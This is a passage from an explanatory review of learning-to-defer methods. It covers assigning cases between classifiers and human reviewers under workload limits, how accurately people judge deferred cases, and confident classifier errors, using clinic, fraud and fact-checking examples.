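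Decoupling also loses some of the intended benefit of joint training. The classifier's part of the loss is the same whoever the reviewers are, so training doesn't lead the classifier to neglect the cases they will decide. In the earlier two-group clinic, it would again learn a boundary that suits neither group. The method is close to comparing confidences, with one network making all the estimates.

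### When the best reviewer gets every case

None of these losses limits how many cases one person receives. Suppose the three doctors in the first table are on salary, so the loss counts only errors, not fees. The clinic has 100 pigmented and 100 unpigmented lesions to pass on each day, and each doctor can read 100 a day. The senior dermatologist is the most accurate on both kinds, so the rule sends her all 200, twice what she can read.

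A simple remedy is to send her cases until she reaches her limit, then send each remaining case to the next best doctor for it. If pigmented and unpigmented lesions arrive evenly mixed, she reads 50 of each. The junior dermatologist gets the remaining pigmented lesions, and the general practitioner gets the remaining unpigmented ones.

| Assignment | Expected errors | Cases for the senior dermatologist |
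|---|---|---|
| Everything to the senior | 15 | 200 |
| Senior until full, then next best | 26.5 | 100 |
| Pigmented to the junior, unpigmented to the senior | 18 | 100 |

The last assignment is the best that respects the limits. It gives the senior dermatologist the cases where replacing her would increase the chance of error most. Using the next best doctor instead raises that chance by 0.20 on an unpigmented lesion, but by only 0.03 on a pigmented one.

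Alves, Leitão and colleagues (2024), in *Cost-Sensitive Learning to Defer to Multiple Experts with Workload Constraints*, set this up as an assignment problem for a whole batch of cases, such as a day's work. Let p be the estimated chance that a candidate is right on a case, and let x be 1 if the candidate gets the case and 0 otherwise. The system then looks for the assignment that solves:

maximise Σ p × x over all cases and candidates

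subject to: every case has exactly one decision-maker, and no reviewer gets more cases than her limit

A general-purpose solver searches for the best assignment. Proving an assignment optimal can take extremely long, so Alves and colleagues set a time limit, and found no significant improvement beyond 60 seconds. The clinic has to collect a batch of cases before it can assign them, which delays the first cases in the batch.

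A fee for each reviewer can also spread the work, as in a 2023 method by Mao and colleagues. The fees in the first table happen to produce the best assignment here. But if the junior dermatologist is away for a day, all 200 lesions go to the senior under the same fees, because the senior's 0.15 is less than the general practitioner's 0.27. Alves and colleagues therefore apply the limits when assigning cases instead of during training, so a manager can change them daily.

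DeCCaF also needs less data than most losses for several reviewers, which require every reviewer's answer on every training case. Offices usually have only one person's answer per case. DeCCaF trains a single model on the whole team's records to predict whether a given reviewer will be right. The model takes the reviewer's identity as an input, and its predictions about a reviewer with few records benefit from what it has learned about her colleagues. Training also weights each case by the cost of getting it wrong.

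The test used a million artificial bank account applications, 1.1% of them fraudulent, generated from anonymised real ones. An alert model flagged suspicious applications, which were then divided among nine simulated analysts and a classifier. Each analyst's chance of error depended on the details of the application, which is more realistic than random flips within one group. The training data held about 2,900 past decisions from each analyst. The results below are for the lower of two alert rates, with the cost of a missed fraud set at 1.

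| Cost of a false alarm | Classifier alone | Random assignment | One-vs-all | DeCCaF |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.011 | 0.96 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.79 |
| 0.057 | 4.58 | 4.0 | 3.63 | 3.4 |
| 0.285 | 14.08 | 12.2 | 11.13 | 10.2 |

*Average cost of errors per 100 alerts*

DeCCaF reduced cost by an average of 8.4% across all six scenarios and was significantly better than one-vs-all in five of them. In the other, shown in the first row of the table, it did no better than random assignment. At the false-alarm cost used in that scenario, the models' predictions of which analyst would be right had an AUROC below 0.5, so their ranking was worse than chance.

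Alves and colleagues credit the advantage over one-vs-all to modelling the team jointly. The comparison can't isolate that effect, because one-vs-all also assigned alerts differently, filling each analyst's quota in turn before moving to the next best. That was the weaker of the two procedures in the clinic example. The test also required the classifier and each analyst to take about a tenth of the alerts, so it measured how well each method chose who should get which alert but gave little evidence about how many alerts should go to people.

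When cases are assigned optimally, the most skilled analyst may receive the hardest ones and score worse than her colleagues. Alves and colleagues suggest giving every analyst some randomly chosen cases, to compare analysts fairly and to retrain the system.

*Probabilistic Learning to Defer* (Nguyen, Do and Carneiro, 2025) handles missing answers and workload together. According to *No Need for "Learning" to Defer?* (Bary, Macq and Petit, 2025), it uses expectation-maximisation, which fills in the missing answers with probabilities, refits the model, and repeats both steps until the estimates settle. The workload limits are part of the same calculation, so they influence training as well as the final assignment.

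### Reviewers who join, leave or change

A rule with one output per reviewer has no output for a doctor who started this morning. Strong, Saha and colleagues (2025), in *Expert-Agnostic Learning to Defer*, replace the reviewer's identity with a description of her skill, worked out from a few past answers. For each class, they count how many of n cases she got right, t, and represent her unknown accuracy with a beta distribution, a standard way to describe uncertainty about a proportion. If the clinic assumes nothing in advance, her estimated accuracy is:

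(t + 1) / (n + 2)

A doctor who was right on 9 of 10 melanomas gets an estimate of 0.83, with a standard deviation of 0.10. One who was right on 2 of 2 gets 0.75, with a standard deviation of 0.19. The formula therefore ranks the first doctor higher, even though the second has made no mistakes. If the clinic knows that a new doctor trained in melanoma, it can start from a higher estimate.

The deferral rule takes these estimates, their uncertainty and the classifier's outputs as input. It learns to compare the classifier's confidence with a reviewer's skill, regardless of which classes that skill covers, so it can work with a doctor whose speciality no training reviewer had. On four sets of medical images, Strong and colleagues report a relative improvement of up to 28% over earlier methods when reviewers were unlike those in training. The main earlier method, L2D-Pop, summarises a reviewer's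 answers in a learned code that can't be interpreted directly.

The set of available reviewers can also change while the system is running. In *Online Learning-to-Defer with Varying Experts*, Dang, Montreuil and colleagues (2026) consider a system that learns from one case at a time. The system is given the case and a list of available reviewers, then either predicts a class or selects one of those reviewers. Afterwards it receives feedback only on whether that choice was right, not on what the other reviewers would have said.

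Such a system has to try options that look inferior, or it would never detect that a reviewer has improved. In the main version, the share of random choices starts at one half and falls with the cube root of the number of cases, reaching 10% at the thousandth case. The system gives more weight to trials of options it rarely chooses, to compensate for having fewer of them. Dang and colleagues prove that, under their assumptions, the average gap between the system and the best fixed linear rule shrinks towards zero. Their bound on this gap is ten times smaller at the millionth case than at the thousandth.

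The random choices would be a serious obstacle in a clinic, because the algorithm sometimes picks a class at random as well as a reviewer. With three diagnoses and three doctors on duty, around the thousandth case one patient in 20 would get a randomly drawn diagnosis. A clinic would have to restrict the random choices to doctors, but the proof covers the algorithm without that restriction.

The main test used 100,000 news stories on four topics and three simulated reviewers. Each reviewer began with perfect knowledge of two topics and guessed on the others. Their expertise then gradually shifted to other topics, and reviewers joined and left during the test. The system kept choosing reviewers who were accurate on the stories they received. Real reviewers' skills may not shift so neatly between topics.

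### Does deferral need training at all?

Bary and colleagues use conformal prediction instead of training a deferral rule. Conformal prediction turns a classifier's probabilities into a set of classes that contains the right one with a chosen frequency. Suppose the clinic chooses 95%. It takes 1,000 photographs with known diagnoses and checks what probability the classifier gave to the correct diagnosis for each. If that probability was at least 0.12 on 95% of them, the set for a new photograph includes every diagnosis with a probability of 0.12 or more. For the photograph with 0.62 for benign, 0.30 for melanoma and 0.08 for other lesions, the set contains benign and melanoma.

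If the set has one member, the classifier's answer is final. Otherwise the photograph goes to the reviewer who best separates the classes still in doubt. The method measures this by her accuracy on past cases where both the correct diagnosis and her answer were in the set. Here are invented records for three doctors, each with 50 cases of every diagnosis:

| Doctor | Right on benign | Right on melanoma | Right on other | Right overall | Right when truth and answer are both benign or melanoma |
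|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 92% | 90% | 50% | 77% | 95% |
| B | 84% | 82% | 96% | 87% | 85% |
| C | 100% | 50% | 90% | 80% | 100% |

The method rightly chooses A over B, although B is more accurate overall. But it would choose C, who calls half of all melanomas "other lesion", because answers outside the set don't count against her. The clinic could prevent such answers by making the doctor choose within the set, as some systems for a single reviewer do.

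The case against learned deferral is stronger if the clinic combines the same records differently. It can estimate each doctor's chance of being right as:

Σ (class probability × doctor's accuracy on that class)

For this photograph, A's chance of being correct is 0.62 × 0.92 + 0.30 × 0.90 + 0.08 × 0.50 = 0.88, while B and C each have 0.84. If a doctor's accuracy depends only on the true diagnosis and the classifier's probabilities are correct, the optimal rule uses this same quantity, and training can't improve on it. Adding a doctor requires only a set of test cases, and removing one requires no retraining. By contrast, several losses used to train deferral produced systems that, with many reviewers, did worse than a classifier that never defers.

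Bary and colleagues also used real people's answers in their experiments. On CIFAR10H, their method reached 99.57% accuracy with a model that was right on 92.39% of images by itself. Picking the most accurate annotator for every image with hindsight gave 98.95%. Their method also spread the work more widely, sending about 4 images to each person it asked, compared with 49 when the most accurate annotator always answered.

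The comparison included no trained deferral method, so these results don't show that training adds nothing. The best accuracy required people to label 5,645 of 9,000 images (63%), and the system could choose from about fifty annotators for each. On the second dataset, where the models were better than the people, the best system asked people about 4 of the 200 questions and improved on its model by only 0.26 percentage points. The main CIFAR10H result assumed about 20 past answers per class from every annotator. With around 15, the method did worse than the annotator who turned out to be best, though a real clinic couldn't identify that person in advance.

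A more basic weakness is that the formula assumes a doctor is equally good at every case of a class, as Bary and colleagues acknowledge. Suppose Doctor A recognised all 42 pigmented melanomas in her record but only 3 of the 8 without pigment. Her accuracy on melanomas is 90%, and the formula uses that figure even when the photograph shows no pigment. Using 3 in 8 instead lowers her chance of being right on this photograph from 0.88 to 0.72, so the case should go to another doctor. A rule that takes the photograph as input could learn this, as DeCCaF's model of the team did with the details of bank applications.

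A clinic can often assign deferred cases without training a model of its doctors when their strengths vary by diagnosis and its staff changes often. When their strengths depend on visible differences between cases with the same diagnosis, the clinic needs a learned model of the reviewers, but that model can be separate from the classifier. The evidence lacks a direct comparison of the two approaches with the same reviewers and the same number of deferred cases.

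### Asking more than one reviewer

The clinic could also send a difficult photograph to several doctors. Montreuil describes the first methods for top-k deferral, which passes a case to the k best candidates instead of one. The methods cover both fixed models and joint training.

The benefit of taking a majority vote among several doctors depends on how much their errors overlap, as well as on their average accuracy. If three doctors are each right on 80% of cases and err independently, their majority is right on 89.6%. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is still right on only 80%, for three times the work. Adding weaker doctors can lower accuracy. If one doctor is right on 95% of cases and two others on 70%, and they err independently, the majority is right on 88.9%, so the clinic would do better to ask only the first doctor.

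Each extra doctor also adds a fee. If each fee is equivalent to 0.05 errors and each doctor is right 80% of the time, consulting three independent doctors instead of one adds 0.10 in fees and prevents an average of 0.096 errors per case, which makes it slightly worse. Several opinions are worth more on cases where an error would be unusually serious.

### Choosing what to send with the case

A reviewer's accuracy also depends on what information comes with the case. In *Consistent Learning-to-Defer with Expert-Conditional Advice*, first released in March 2026, the system chooses a reviewer and a source of information together, before seeing the source's contents. The best pair has the lowest total of expected error, the reviewer's fee and the source's fee. In this invented example, the clinic can pay 0.03 for a magnified image.

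| Reviewer | Fee | Error rate, photograph only | Total | Error rate with magnified image | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dermatologist | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.08 | 0.21 |
| General practitioner | 0.02 | 0.25 | 0.27 | 0.10 | **0.15** |

With only the photograph, the dermatologist is a better choice than the general practitioner. The magnified image doesn't help the dermatologist enough to justify its fee, but it helps the general practitioner so much that choosing him and buying the image is the best option. A clinic that chose the reviewer first and then the information would miss this option.

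Training the two choices with separate losses and multiplying the losses can also lead to the wrong reviewer. Suppose the first reviewer's total is 0.10 without extra information and 0.90 with it, while the second's is 0.20 either way. The best choice is the first reviewer without the information. With one common type of loss, however, the product in effect scores each reviewer by twice the square root of her two totals multiplied together. The first scores 0.60 and the second 0.40, so the system picks the second. The first reviewer loses because of her high total with the extra information, even though nobody would choose that option.

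The proposed method instead predicts each pair's error from whether one reference reviewer, who has no extra information, gets the case right. For example, a pair might err on 10% of the cases the reference reviewer gets right and 60% of those the reviewer gets wrong. If the reference reviewer errs on 20% of cases, the pair's error rate is 0.8 × 0.10 + 0.2 × 0.60 = 0.20. The reference reviewer's result is known for every training case, so even cases where the clinic never bought the extra information improve the estimate.

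The reviewers in the experiments were all models. In one task, three language models checked factual claims, with four ways of retrieving passages as the sources. The other task was fraud detection. When training included every source, the new method had the lowest average loss at every fee tested, but the margins over an extra-class loss for pairs were small (0.576 against 0.584 at one fee on the claims, and 0.253 against 0.258 at one fee on fraud). When the number of purchases for training was fixed, buying one or a few sources for many cases usually worked better than buying all of them for fewer cases. These losses were measured on the development data, which was also used to choose settings, so they may be somewhat lower than they would be on new data.

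## How well do people judge the cases passed to them?

Deferring helps only if the reviewer is more accurate than the classifier on the deferred cases, but a clinic planning such a system rarely knows how accurate its reviewer is on them. It usually has her past record on the ordinary mix of photographs, from before a model chose which ones she saw. Training a deferral rule on that record means assuming that she will judge a photograph the same way after a model passes it to her.

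### Why a past record can mislead

Deferred cases tend to be harder for people as well as for the model. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025) measured this at Google DeepMind on 1,918 sentences written by the company's Gemini model. The task was to decide whether each sentence was factually accurate. An AI rater searched the web and rated each sentence up to 50 times. Its answer was the most common rating, and its confidence was the share of ratings that matched that answer. Then 475 people, recruited online without a test of fact-checking skill, rated the sentences unaided. Each sentence got about 5.5 human ratings, and the majority rating counted as the human answer. The last row of the table follows from the other two.

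| Sentences | Number | AI rater right | Human majority right |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| AI confidence of 0.62 or less | 280 | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| AI confidence above 0.62 | 1,638 | 92.4% | 82.2% |

People were less accurate than the AI rater overall but more accurate on the 280 sentences where its rating was uncertain. Using their answers for those sentences raises system accuracy from 87.7% to 89.3%, a gain of 1.6 percentage points. Assuming that people were as accurate on those sentences as they were overall (80.6%) would give a predicted gain of 0.146 × (0.806 − 0.605) = 2.9 points, where 0.146 is the 280 sentences' share of the total and 0.605 is the AI rater's accuracy on them. People rated these sentences mixed in with all the others, so the 1.6-point estimate accounts for the sentences being harder but not for any change in how people work when they receive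 only those.

The proportion of positives can also change among the cases passed to a person. Suppose a dermatologist recognises 70% of melanomas and 95% of benign moles. If a tenth of her photographs show melanoma, she is right on 92.5% of them. If the classifier keeps the obvious benign moles and half of the remaining photographs show melanoma, she is right on 82.5%, even though her recognition rates for melanomas and benign moles are the same. Those rates may change too, because a doctor who expects more melanomas may call more doubtful moles melanoma.

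Harder cases take longer to judge. Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021), in *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, studied a system that looks for animals in photographs from automatic cameras in the Serengeti. They allow about 1 second for a person to check an easy photograph and 5 to 10 seconds for a difficult one. They estimate that having the system defer only about 1,000 of 109,000 photographs a month would cut human work from 302 hours, at 10 seconds for every photograph, to at most 3. If each easy photograph takes 1 second instead, the original work is about 33 hours, and the 1% of photographs that the system defers account for about 9% of it.

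A clinic that calculates its deferral rate from a dermatologist's average reading time will therefore send her more cases than she can finish. She then has to hurry or let the queue grow. Neither Jain and colleagues nor Bondi and colleagues varied the length of the queue, so their experiments can't show how much a backlog reduces accuracy.

### Telling people that the model deferred

Bondi and colleagues tested whether people judge a deferred case differently when they know the model deferred it. They showed 80 deferred photographs to each of 198 people recruited online, who rated how sure they were that an animal was present. Participants saw 20 photographs with no message, 20 with a message that the model had deferred, 20 with the model's guess, and 20 with both the deferral message and the guess. The researchers assigned photographs to these conditions at random, and participants didn't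 know that the model had deferred all 80.

| | Model's guess hidden | Model's guess shown |
|---|---|---|
| Deferral not mentioned | 58.4% | About 56.5% |
| Deferral mentioned | 61.9% | About 59% |

*Accuracy of participants. The right-hand column follows from the averages that Bondi and colleagues report.*

Telling participants that the classifier had deferred, without showing its guess, raised their accuracy by 3.5 percentage points. Bondi and colleagues think participants inferred that the photograph was difficult and concentrated harder, but they didn't record how long people spent on each photograph. Showing the guess lowered accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%, averaged over both kinds of deferral message.

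The model's guess did harm because people and the model tended to make mistakes on the same photographs. Without any message, participants already agreed with the model on 69.6% of the photographs it classified correctly but only 44.9% of those it got wrong, so wrong guesses could change a larger share of answers than correct ones could. When the guess was the only message, accuracy rose by 5.1 points on the photographs the model got right and fell by 8.7 points on those it got wrong. People who were less confident in their own answer followed the guess more often.

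The harm from showing people the model's guess depends on how often the model is right. Bondi and colleagues chose the 80 photographs so that the model was right on exactly half. If the two effects stayed the same, showing the guess would make no overall difference when the model was right on 63% of deferred photographs, and would help above that. In their full test set, the model was right on 57.7% of the 1,297 photographs that the system deferred, so the harm would probably be smaller in use than in the experiment. The participants' lead over the model, 61.9% against 50% in the experiment, would also shrink, to perhaps five points.

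The benefit of mentioning the deferral may not last either. Each participant saw photographs with and without the message, and may have taken its absence to mean that a photograph was easy. A dermatologist who sees the same label on every referred photograph has no such contrast. Two experts on the Serengeti photographs also did better when they knew about the deferral, but that is too few to show that specialists respond like the online participants. Bondi and colleagues doubt that their specific results will hold for other datasets or levels of expertise.

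### Showing the evidence without the verdict

A model can show people what it found without showing them its answer. Jain and colleagues tested this with ten separate groups, averaging 72 people each. This time, people rated only uncertain cases, which were sentences on which the AI rater's confidence was 0.75 or less. One group had no help, and the others saw different parts of the AI rater's work, such as its search results, the quotations it selected from web pages, its reasoning, its verdict or its confidence.

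Showing people the search results and selected quotations was the only form of help that significantly raised average accuracy on the 280 least certain sentences. People who saw both were right on 73.3% of the sentences, compared with 69.3% for the unaided group. The table separates the sentences that the AI rater got right from those it got wrong.

| What people saw | Accuracy where the AI was right | Accuracy where the AI was wrong |
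|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% |
| Search results and quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% |
| The same, plus reasoning and verdicts | 86% | Significantly lower than with no help |

The full output helped most when the AI rater was right but misled people when it was wrong, so it gave no clear gain overall. The quotations helped when the rater was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong. They may have been useful even where the rater had drawn the wrong conclusion from them. The exact size of the gain is unclear because the table's figures for the unaided group imply an average closer to 67% than the reported 69.3%.

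Another group saw two full arguments, one that the sentence was accurate and one that it was inaccurate. The arguments neither misled nor helped them. This group had twice as much text to read as in the next longest condition, and some may have ignored it.

Jain and colleagues then collected enough ratings with quotations to take majority votes. Individuals were right on 75.1% of the 280 sentences and majorities on 84.5%. Using the majority votes brought the whole system's accuracy to 91.3%. With only one reviewer per sentence, the expected accuracy from the same ratings is about 89.8%. Some of the improvement may also have come from practice, since people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

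In a later round, unaided individuals from the same pool, who now had more experience, judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Quotations no longer helped them on the uncertain sentences, and seeing the AI rater's full output, including its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate. An aid that helps new reviewers can therefore hinder them a few months later. Passing uncertain sentences to people still raised system accuracy, to 90.3%.

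Jain and colleagues chose the confidence threshold using the same sentences on which they measured the system, so these system accuracies may be somewhat higher than it would achieve on new sentences. This affects the comparisons between forms of help less, because the threshold was the same for every group.

### Screening results from readers whose work never changed

Medical studies often estimate the benefit of deferral from old records. They run a model on past scans, use its decisions where it is confident, and use the radiologists' original decisions for the rest. This allows very large samples, but the radiologists made those decisions while reading every scan, not just the ones a model would defer.

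Leibig, Brehmer and colleagues (2022), in *Combining the strengths of radiologists and AI for breast cancer screening*, used this method on data from the German screening programme. Their model scores each set of breast X-rays for suspicion of cancer. It clears scans below a lower threshold as normal, marks those above an upper threshold as suspicious, and passes the rest to a radiologist. They chose the thresholds using one set of scans, then tested them on 82,851 others from two screening sites that had supplied no training data. Sensitivity is the share of cancers found, and specificity is the share of healthy women correctly cleared.

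| Who decides | Sensitivity | Specificity |
|---|---|---|
| One radiologist | 87.2% | 93.4% |
| Model alone | 84.6% | 91.3% |
| Model when confident, radiologist otherwise | 89.8% | 94.3% |

For every 1,000 cancers in the data, the divided system finds 26 more than a single radiologist, and for every 1,000 healthy women it raises about ten fewer false alarms. The model is worse than the radiologist on both measures when it has to decide every scan. It would also correctly clear 63.0% of scans as normal without a radiologist.

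The two thresholds have opposite effects on the share of referred cases that are cancers. In an invented group of 10,000 women, 60 (0.6%) have cancer. If the model clears 6,300 women, two of whom have cancer, the share among the other 3,700 rises to about 1.6%. If it also decides 150 highly suspicious scans, 36 of them cancers, the remaining 3,550 contain 22 cancers, and the share falls back to 0.6%. Leibig and colleagues report that the scans their system refers contain cancer about as often as scans in the whole population. A system with only the lower threshold would change the share much more.

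The referred scans may be harder to read than the others even if they contain a similar share of cancers, and the simulation only partly accounts for this. It uses each radiologist's actual decision on each referred scan, so it includes the errors they made on difficult ones. It can't include changes in their accuracy after most of the easy scans are removed from their workload. If half of the cancers were in the referred group, a fall of about five points in radiologists' sensitivity on those cancers would cancel the whole gain of 2.6 points. More time per scan could instead improve their accuracy.

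Another limit is that the records include only cancers that the screening programme found, and leave out those that both radiologists missed or that appeared between screenings. A radiologist's sensitivity of 87.2% is therefore the share of the cancers that two readers found together. The company Vara funded the study, employed several of its researchers and took part in the analysis, which is another reason to want independent tests.

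Another medical system, CoDoC (Dvijotham and colleagues, 2023), divides cases in much the same way, using a model's confidence scores to choose between the model and clinicians. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist*, a 2025 study that cites CoDoC, applies this approach to liver scarring. The model was better at recognising early scarring, and radiologists were better at recognising cirrhosis, the most advanced stage. Dividing the cases reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 73.7% to 92.0% on the test sets. A hospital would still need to know how accurately radiologists judge the remaining 8% to 26% when those are the only scans they see.

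*Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening*, published in January 2025, is a prospective study of AI in German screening, where two radiologists independently read each woman's scans and a conference may settle the doubtful ones. Unlike a simulation on old records, a study of routine use can include the effects of changes in readers' attention and workload. But the number of cancers found across a programme doesn't measure how accurately radiologists judge the scans referred to them. An increase could come from the model's warnings, from radiologists having more time, or from both, so a study has to report the referred scans separately.

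### Dividing the cases or advising on every case

A model can also advise a person on every case instead of deciding some cases itself. If people combined its advice correctly with what they knew, this would be at least as accurate as any way of dividing the cases between them, because they could follow the model whenever it was more likely to be right. Researchers disagree about how far real people fall short of this.

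*Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) reports a large experiment whose results support dividing cases between radiologists and AI. In the experiment, 227 professional radiologists read chest X-rays from 324 past patients. Each radiologist read some X-rays with no other information, some with an AI's probabilities for different diseases, some with the patient's clinical history, and some with both. The study took the average opinion of five experienced chest specialists as the correct answer.

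The AI used only the X-ray, yet it was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. When they saw its probabilities, the average gap between their estimates and the AI's shrank by 18%, but their accuracy didn't improve on average, and they took about 4% longer. Seeing the probabilities helped when the AI was confident that a disease was absent, but did harm when the AI was unsure, which is when a deferral rule would send the case to a radiologist.

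Agarwal and colleagues attribute this to two errors. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence too little weight compared with their own, and they treated the two as independent although both came largely from the same X-ray. Suppose that half of a group of patients have a disease. A radiologist sees a shadow on one X-ray and puts the probability at 60%, which is odds of 1.5 to 1. The AI gives 70%, or odds of 2.33 to 1, but has used nothing beyond what she has already taken into account. The right answer is still 60%. Treating the two as independent means multiplying the odds, which gives 3.5 to 1, or 78%. With the average weights that Agarwal and colleagues estimated, the calculation is:

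1.5^0.88 × 2.33^0.26 = 1.78, a probability of 64%

She discounts the AI heavily and still moves in the wrong direction. Counting the same evidence twice can make her decisions worse, while underweighting the advice would only make it help less than it should.

Agarwal and colleagues then calculated the best way to divide the X-rays for one finding among the AI alone, a radiologist alone and a radiologist who sees the AI's prediction. If a missed diagnosis is considered serious enough, radiologists take part in 51% of cases, and in most of those they don't see the prediction. Compared with radiologists reading every case unaided, the most accurate division leads to less harm from errors overall and saves $4.90 per patient, out of a reading fee of about $10. Like the screening results, these figures are calculated from decisions people made under other conditions, and no radiologist worked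 under the policy. They also note that selecting cases may change what people expect of the cases they receive.

Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025), in *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, reached a similar conclusion in an online fact-checking experiment. People gave AI predictions too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own information, and they put in less effort when the AI was confident. The best policy automated the cases where the AI was confident and passed the uncertain ones to people along with the AI's prediction, though showing the prediction added negligible benefit over automating the same cases without showing it. This evidence is stronger than the radiology calculation in one respect, because the method also predicted how well collaboration policies would perform on new data. *A Sufficient Statistic for Designing and Evaluating Human-AI Collaboration*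 (Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky, 2024), the registered plan for the second round, called for 2,000 participants, each judging eight claims under every condition.

Jain and colleagues found something similar. When people rated every sentence, help from the AI made them more accurate, but they were still less accurate than the AI rater alone. Adding people improved on the AI's accuracy only when the AI rated the sentences it was confident about and people rated the rest.

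Supporters of advice can reply that the radiologists and the AI both had useful information, and that these experiments show people using the advice poorly. Radiologists who saw a patient's clinical history, which the AI did not have, came 4.0% closer to the specialists' answer. Ideally combining a radiologist's estimate with the AI's would give an AUROC of 0.88, compared with 0.85 for the AI alone. The average also hides large differences between radiologists, 48% of whom did improve with the AI's help. If cases are strictly divided between the AI and radiologists, a radiologist contributes nothing to an X-ray that the AI keeps, even if the patient's history would have changed the diagnosis.

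Advice can also help doctors recognise and explain uncertainty, even when it does little for their accuracy. In *Uncertainty-aware large language models for explainable disease diagnosis*, medical experts worked through 200 cases with a language model that was less accurate than they were. Its help didn't substantially improve their diagnoses, but they got 10.7% better at recognising when a diagnosis was uncertain and 26.3% better at explaining why. The model disagreed with 28 of the experts' 38 wrong first diagnoses and only 14 of their 162 correct ones, so a disagreement was a fairly good sign that a case needed another look.

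The other argument for advice is that a person remains responsible for every case and can catch the model's confident mistakes. Regulators often expect this. According to Agarwal and colleagues, the AI tools that the US Food and Drug Administration has approved for clinical decisions typically support a doctor instead of working alone. Leibig and colleagues calculated their results as if the model decided the cases it was confident about, but in practice they would show the radiologist a prefilled normal report, or a warning if she had overlooked a suspicious scan. This design keeps a person on each scan, but it also lets the model's advice influence her, which the simulation left out. The fact-checkers put in less effort when they had advice, which suggests that some radiologists would approve the prefilled reports with little attention.

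Better advice might narrow the gap. In an interview with the MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, Moehring suggests training people to combine probabilities, or building AI tools that focus on information people aren't already using. Such tools would reduce double counting because the model's evidence would be more independent of the reader's. This might mean accepting a model that is less accurate alone to make the model and reader more accurate together.

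Neither design is safe in every setting. *A No Free Lunch Theorem for Human-AI Collaboration* (2024) proves that a general strategy for combining predictions can be reliable, in the paper's sense, only if it in effect always follows the same party. This holds even when one party is highly confident. Collaboration becomes possible with further knowledge, for example if one party can recognise obvious cases. With either design, an organisation therefore needs data on how its model's errors relate to its reviewers' errors.

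Current evidence favors dividing cases between the model and people when the aim is accuracy, the model is well calibrated, and its confident answers are more accurate than those of the people available. It favors having the model advise people when they hold important information about nearly every patient, or when the law requires a person to decide. Many clinics will want a mixture, in which the model decides the clearest cases and the reviewer gets selected evidence on the rest.

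### What to tell a reviewer, and how to measure her accuracy

A reviewer should know that the model passed the case on because it was unsure. Telling her takes no extra work, and it helped in the one experiment that tested this message on its own. She should also get any information relevant to the case, such as the quotations for the fact-checkers and the clinical history for the radiologists. A dermatologist might get an earlier photograph of the same mole.

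The model's guess should stay hidden at first. Showing it lowered accuracy for the Serengeti photographs and for X-rays on which the AI was unsure, and brought a negligible benefit in the fact-checking experiment. If a clinic still wants its dermatologist to see the guess, it can ask for her own diagnosis first. Jain and colleagues cite earlier research in which making an initial decision reduced over-reliance. The clinic can also compare her diagnoses before and after she sees the guess to check whether it helps. If seeing it leads her to correct 12 wrong diagnoses in a month but change 20 correct ones to wrong ones, the clinic should stop showing it.

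The clinic should measure the dermatologist's accuracy on cases that the model actually deferred, read in her usual queue with the messages she will normally get. It should record her sensitivity and specificity separately, so that a change in the mix of cases doesn't look like a change in skill, and it should score the model on the same photographs. As with training labels, the correct answers should not come from her. If the clinic will rely on one dermatologist per case, it should use individual accuracy, not the accuracy of a majority vote.

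A small sample often won't show how well a reviewer judges deferred cases. If the reviewer is right about 70% of the time, the 95% margin of error is about 13 percentage points with 50 cases and about five with 280. To get a larger sample, a clinic can collect cases for longer or pool the results of several reviewers, though pooling hides the differences between them.

The clinic can test whether deferral itself changes her judgement by adding some photographs that the model would have kept to her queue, and by sending her some deferred photographs without a label. Comparing days with labels to days without them would be better than mixing labelled and unlabelled photographs on the same day, because she would have less reason to take a missing label as a sign that a case is easy. The clinic should repeat the measurement when the model, the threshold or the staff changes, and after some months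 even if nothing has changed. The fact-checkers' accuracy, for example, rose by more than seven points between the first and last rounds, enough to change both the best threshold and which help was worth showing.

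## Who checks the cases the classifier keeps?

If the clinic's classifier gives a melanoma a 0.97 probability of being benign, its answer is final and the dermatologist never sees the photograph. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost described this problem in *Beat the Machine* (2011). They call cases a model is unsure about "known unknowns" and its confident errors "unknown unknowns". The usual methods of choosing cases for people to label pick the ones the model is least certain about, so they tend to miss the unknown unknowns. In an example from Google Research's *Uncovering Unknown Unknowns in Machine Learning*, a person checks whether a photograph shows a cat if the model is unsure, but not if it is certain.

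Some confident errors are discovered even if nobody checks the classifier's decisions. For example, a cardholder will report a fraudulent payment that the bank's model missed. But if a filter passes a hateful web page as harmless, the filter's owner will usually never find out. A missed melanoma will probably be discovered eventually, but perhaps years later and at another hospital.

### How a classifier becomes confidently wrong

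In *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (2016), Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues trace confident errors mainly to a mismatch between the training data and the cases a model is used on. A separate detector for novel cases can catch some of these errors. In one method that Ruggieri and Pugnana describe, a second network learns to reconstruct the training images, and the system rejects any new image this network can't reconstruct.

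A novelty detector is less useful when the case looks ordinary. Jones, Sagawa and colleagues (2020), in *Selective Classification Can Magnify Disparities Across Groups*, give the example of fluid around the lung, which doctors commonly treat with a chest tube. A model trained on X-rays can learn to detect the tube instead of the fluid. It then does poorly on patients with fluid but no tube, who may still need diagnosis and treatment. An X-ray without a tube isn't unusual, so the detector is unlikely to flag it.

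When a classifier is overconfident, more of its errors score above the deferral threshold, even on familiar kinds of case. Someone who understands the deferral rule may also manipulate an input so that the classifier keeps a case it should have deferred.

### Overconfidence in current models

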